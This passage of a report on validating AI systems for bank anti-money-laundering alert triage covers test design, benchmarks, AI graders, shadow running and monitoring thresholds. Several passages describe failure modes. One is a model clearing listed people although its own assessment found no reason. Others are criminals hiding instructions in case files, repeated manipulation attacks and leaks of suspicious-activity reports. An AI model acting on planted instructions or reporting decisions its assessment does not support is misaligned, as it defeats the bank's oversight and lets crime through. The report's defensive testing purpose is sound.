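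All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed people it should always have caught. A bug had given 21 listed customers dates of birth that really conflicted with the list. With those customers excluded, the rule missed nobody, but the models missed 1.6 to 2.2% and all three failed. Two such customers had already appeared in the pilot, but Huyut had not investigated the rule's misses there. A bank should run a simple program with predictable answers on its own test set and find the cause of every unexpected result.

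A test set needs more examples of rare crimes than a random sample would contain. If a type of fraud causes one alert in 500, a random sample of 1,000 alerts contains about two examples. The bank can add 100 more and report the results for that type separately. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that averages can hide rare but severe failures. To estimate the overall error rate, the bank then weights each type's error rate by that type's real share of alerts.

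The set should also cover the languages and customer groups the bank serves. Huyut's name search found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name. An additional search method raised this to 74%. The people it still missed never reached the language models, so a test that started from the alerts would not have revealed the largest fault in the system. To test the AI, the bank can change only the name or language in a file and check that the recommendation stays the same.

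Test cases must not overlap with training data. Torres and colleagues sorted their alerts by time and used the earliest 70% for training, the next 10% for adjusting settings and the latest 20% for testing. They also kept test cases out of the archive that the AI could search, where it might have found the answers. A bank should also hide part of the test set from its own engineers, because a prompt that they have adjusted twenty times may fit the test cases they can see better than it fits new ones.

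### Why past decisions are an imperfect answer key

The cheapest way to score an AI on old alerts is to compare its decisions with what analysts decided at the time, but analysts make mistakes and rarely learn how a case turned out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old alerts involved real crime and analysts escalated only 35 of those 50. If the AI escalates all 50, this method counts 15 of its correct decisions as false alarms.

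A correct decision also doesn't show that the summary was sound. Zhang and colleagues published two doubtful money-mule narratives, and both would have passed a check against an answer key that contained only the analysts' verdicts. The bank therefore needs separate keys for the outcome, the facts a summary must include, and the conclusions the evidence supports.

Specialists can write better answer keys by reinvestigating old cases without seeing the original decision or the AI's answer. If two specialists each spend five hours per case, 200 cases take 2,000 hours, so most banks will have to be selective. They should choose cases where the AI and the analyst disagreed, plus a random sample where they agreed, to catch mistakes that both made. The key also needs an "unknown" category for cases the specialists can't settle.

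### Public benchmarks

Public tests can help a bank choose which models to try, though none covers all of alert triage. *Toward An Agentic Approach in Anti-Money Laundering Investigation for Typology Classification*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses language models to classify types of laundering. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tracing stolen cryptocurrency. The table compares these with two tests on alerts.

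| Source | Task | Data | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ICLR paper | Name the type of laundering | AMLNet, synthetic | Two language models in sequence | 72.24% correct |
| Fu and colleagues | Trace stolen funds | 24 real cases | GPT-6 Astra | On average, 81% of submitted transfers were relevant, and the agent found 60% of the relevant ones |
| Torres and colleagues | Dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert | Mainly SynthAML, synthetic | Unnamed language model with search and checks | Found 75% of the alerts it should escalate; 53% of its escalations were right |
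| Huyut | Clear or escalate a sanctions alert | Real lists, synthetic customers | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, Gemma 4 31B | Missed 1.5 to 2.2% of listed people, before the correction |

The ICLR paper distinguishes three types of laundering. Structuring splits money into payments below a reporting threshold, layering passes it through chains of transfers, and integration turns it into assets that look legitimate. One model identified integration with 99.67% accuracy, and another told layering from structuring with 70.50% accuracy. A single model doing the whole task got 22.89% right, while always naming the most common of the three types would get at least 33%. The two-model system beat older machine-learning methods by 7 to 12 points. But none of the three labels means "innocent", so the invented student would receive a laundering label whatever the model did, and the scores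 don't measure how well the system clears innocent customers.

Fu and colleagues used real thefts, which makes their test more realistic. The agent started with a few known transfers and decided which accounts to look up next. It found under 2% of the relevant transfers in each of the three largest cases, a serious weakness that is not visible in its average scores. In the theft from the exchange Bybit, 94% of the transfers it submitted were relevant, but it found only about 1% of all the relevant transfers. An investigator who checked only the submitted transfers would think the work was excellent. The thefts date from 2018 to 2025 and were reported publicly, so a 2026 model's training data may include accounts of them.

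Results from Torres and colleagues suggest that a bank should test its older software alongside the language model. A language model without search escalated 60% of the alerts it should have, and 31% of its escalations were right. A machine-learning model that analysed links between accounts did better, at 71% and 46%.

A published score may also rest on very little data. Naik and colleagues report that a small open model identified the crimes behind suspicious funds with about 85% recall and precision, but the test had only four samples. They present the result as a pilot observation, and a bank should treat it the same way.

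### What synthetic data cannot show

IBM AML and SAML-D are large public sets of artificial transactions. They are especially useful because their designers know which transactions represent laundering, whereas a real bank never fully knows. Naik and colleagues turned these records into prompts by adding policy text and a form for the answer. A bank can use such tests to find invented payments, wrong totals and invalid forms cheaply and without risk to real customers.

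However, the data contain only payments, while a case file also contains messages, invoices and earlier notes. A bank therefore cannot use the data alone to test whether a summary omits something like the villa message, or whether the AI follows an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email. The bank can write such documents itself, but the test then measures how the AI handles invented documents rather than real ones.

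Artificial crime also reflects what its designers think crime looks like. *AMLNet* (2025) uses fixed rules to insert structuring, layering and integration based on patterns from AUSTRAC. A model can score well by learning those rules and still miss a scheme they don't cover. The designers also choose how common crime is in the data, so a false-positive rate measured on it won't apply to a bank's alerts.

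SynthAML, which has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, is closer to real data because its designers fitted it to confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. As a result, it probably also reflects that bank's particular customers and alert rules. No synthetic dataset shows how analysts respond to a summary or how criminals respond to the AI. A bank therefore has good reason to reject a system that does badly on synthetic data, but one that does well still needs further testing before the bank relies on it.

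### How much does a clean test prove?

Before release, the bank runs the tests described in earlier sections: matched pairs for leaks, reliability tables for calibration, planted facts for the fact-recall gap, and repeated attacks. It should check the model's steps as well as its final answer. One of Huyut's models missed 24 listed people after the correction. In 17 of those cases, the model cleared the person even though it had found no reason to do so in its assessment. Ordinary software can catch such contradictions by comparing the assessment fields with the decision.

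Suppose the chat assistant reveals no SAR in 300 independent trials. If it leaked in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no leak would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If a bank finds no leaks in 300 independent trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper 95% bound. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 leaks. When no trial leaks, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bank needs about 3,000 trials without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

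The trials also have to be independent. If the bank asks one question about each of 60 customers' files in five different wordings, and the wording makes no difference, it effectively has only 60 trials, and the upper bound is about 5%.

### Running the same case again

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same case can differ. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test may pass once and fail the next time on an unchanged system. In one run of the Bybit case, GPT-6 Astra kept 45% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while its average over three runs was 52%.

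An agent's searches vary too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which agents averaged 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs of a task, and inconsistency predicted failure. In research cited by *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), agents used tools in mostly the same order across runs (a similarity score of about 0.87) but varied the inputs more (about 0.69). In the student's case, one run might search messages from March and find the villa, while another might search only April.

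If the AI omits the villa message in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem nine times in ten, and a set of ten runs will still miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The bank should run each important case many times and report the worst result as well as the average. If the AI's recommendation keeps changing, the case should go to a person. The bank also needs to test more cases, because ten summaries of the student's file don't show how the AI would summarize a scam victim's file.

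A bank can reduce variation between runs by fixing more of the process in software. In the tests in *Harness Engineering*, a program that rejected badly formed plans before the agent called any tool made repeated runs fully reproducible. An agent can still make the same mistake every time, so the bank must measure accuracy separately.

### Using one AI to grade another

Five runs of 1,000 test cases produce 5,000 summaries, more than specialists can read closely. Banks will therefore want an AI grader, a language model that scores another model's output.

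AI models that grade other models' work can be too generous. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models rated their own and one another's explanations of how risky different types of merchant are. On a scale from 0 to 10, their scores averaged 0.46 points higher than those of 26 payments experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own work 0.77 points above the other models' consensus, while GPT-5.1 rated its own 0.33 points below it. Hiding which model wrote each explanation reduced these biases by about a quarter but didn't reverse them.

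Graders' error rates vary widely between tasks. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT graders missed 90.7% of the invented statements in a mental-health chatbot's replies. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader for legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time, passing about 3% of the wrong answers and rejecting 15% of the right ones. The human raters in that check had official answers to compare against, so their task was much clearer than judging whether a case summary is complete.

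A grader that works on analysts' text may fail on AI text. In *BenGER* (2026), one model met the standard for replacing a reviewer on legal answers written by people but not on those written by AI, though the sample was very small. Testing with planted errors can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. In work by Fox and colleagues, a grader recognised the faulty medical note in 94% of pairs when the researchers had added or altered a fact themselves, but in 83% when physicians had curated the errors.

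Adding graders helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent graders a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they err on the same items. A panel of ten graders, made from five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, had a correlation of 0.206, so it gave about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which by the formula makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. The leading models still gave better verdicts, so a bank should use them, but it shouldn't treat three matching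 votes as three separate confirmations.

Agreement among automated graders doesn't prove that people would agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders agreed with one another more than three human reviewers did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average. That average was itself an unreliable standard, because the human reviewers barely agreed on how comprehensive the answers were.

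The bank should first test the grader on summaries with known faults. *CLExEval* (2026) does this with 142 clinical outputs that experts had scored as failures. Once the bank has measured the grader's error rates, it can correct the total. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 summaries had omissions, and a check that caught 36.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the rest raised 124 flags. Reporting 12.4% would understate the problem, but the bank can recover the true rate:

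(12.4% − 6.2%) ÷ (36.9% − 6.2%) ≈ 20%.

This works only if the two error rates hold for the bank's own summaries. Fox and colleagues found that both rose steeply on real commercial notes, so the bank has to measure them on its own material. Specialists should also read every summary that graders disagree on and a random sample of those that pass.

### Running beside the analysts

In shadow running, the AI processes live alerts, but analysts don't see its output and it can't change a case. If it recommends closing the student's alert, the analyst decides without knowing that. The bank later compares the AI's recommendations with the analysts' decisions, and specialists review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

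This stage tests the AI on current crime, incomplete files and the bank's own software. Confidentiality rules still apply because the AI reads real records. The bank also needs staff to review shadow escalations promptly. If the AI finds evidence of laundering in an alert that an analyst closed, the bank may have reason to suspect a crime and can't dismiss the result as test data.

Shadow running can't show whether analysts will accept the AI's mistakes, because they never see its output. It also provides little evidence of how criminals would adapt to the AI once it affected their cases.

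### Releasing in stages

The bank can start by using AI drafting for one type of alert and a small share of cases. Randomly assigning alerts to analysts with and without AI help provides the comparison group that the money-mule study lacked. Seeded cases in both groups show whether the AI makes analysts better or worse at catching errors.

Each stage should last until the bank has collected enough cases. If the bank gets 200 alerts a day and gives the AI 5% of them, it needs 30 days to collect 300 cases. Managers should set the conditions for moving on before the stage begins, because they may accept weak results once a backlog is growing. If the AI moves from making recommendations to closing alerts automatically, the bank should treat the change as a new release with its own shadow period.

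### Monitoring closures and retesting changes

Huyut recommends drawing the human review sample from the alerts that the AI cleared, because that is where missed crime would be. Suppose the AI closes 10,000 alerts and specialists find three wrong closures in a random sample of 600. The estimated total is

3 ÷ 600 × 10,000 = 50.

The 95% range is roughly 10 to 145. If the true figure were 10, a sample of 600 would contain three or more wrong closures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 145, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the bank reviewed 2,400 alerts and found 12 wrong closures, the estimate would still be 50, but the range would narrow to about 26 to 87. If the specialists notice only 70% of wrong closures, the estimate rises to about 71.

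A halt threshold has to allow for chance as well. Suppose the bank reviews 600 closures a month and stops automatic closure when it finds four wrong ones. If the true error rate is 0.2%, chance alone will trigger a halt in about 3% of months, compared with about 85% of months if the rate is 1%. A lower threshold detects a high error rate sooner but interrupts automatic closure more often. At five minutes each, the 600 reviews take 50 hours, and a full investigation of each alert would take far longer.

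A single confirmed SAR disclosure or an unauthorised action on an account justifies stopping the relevant function at once, without waiting for a monthly sample.

Payzun and colleagues recommend that after each change to the system, the bank rerun cases that passed before, known failures and high-risk scenarios. The bank should compare the two versions case by case. If the old version fails 20 of 500 cases and the new one fails a different 20, the error rate is the same, but customers like those in the 20 new failures may now be at risk.

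The table gives a starting point. Its thresholds are illustrative, except for the 2-point margin, which comes from Huyut's experiment. That margin may be too loose for live use, because a bank could miss up to 20 more of every 1,000 listed customers.

| Failure | Test | Measure | Example threshold | Event that halts the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a SAR | Matched pairs and direct questions | Disclosures; guesser's score | None in 3,000 independent trials; at most 428 of 800 pairs | One confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised person |
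| Unsupported statement | Specialists compare summaries with the records | Share of statements without support | At most 1% | An invented transaction reaches a filed SAR |
| Overstated confidence | Reliability table for each alert type | Gap between stated and actual rates | At most 5 points | A gap above 10 points in any alert type |
| Missing exculpatory fact | Planted facts, with repeated runs | Share kept; fact-recall gap | At least 95% kept; gap of at most 5 points | The search stops returning customer messages |
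| Manipulation by a criminal | Attacks revised over many attempts | Share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds | At most 1% within 150 attempts | An instruction in a file changes a live case |
| Wrong closure | Independent re-review of a random sample | Wrong closures found | At most 3 in 600 | Four or more in a sample, or one fault affecting a batch |
| More misses than the old rule | Both systems on the same cases | Difference in miss rate | Upper end of the 95% range below 2 points (Huyut) | A new version exceeds the margin |
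| Unstable recommendation | Ten runs of each important case | Share of cases with conflicting answers | At most 2% | Nightly test cases change without an approved update |
| Weak human review | Seeded cases in the live queue | Share of planted errors caught | At least 70% | Below 50% in any month |
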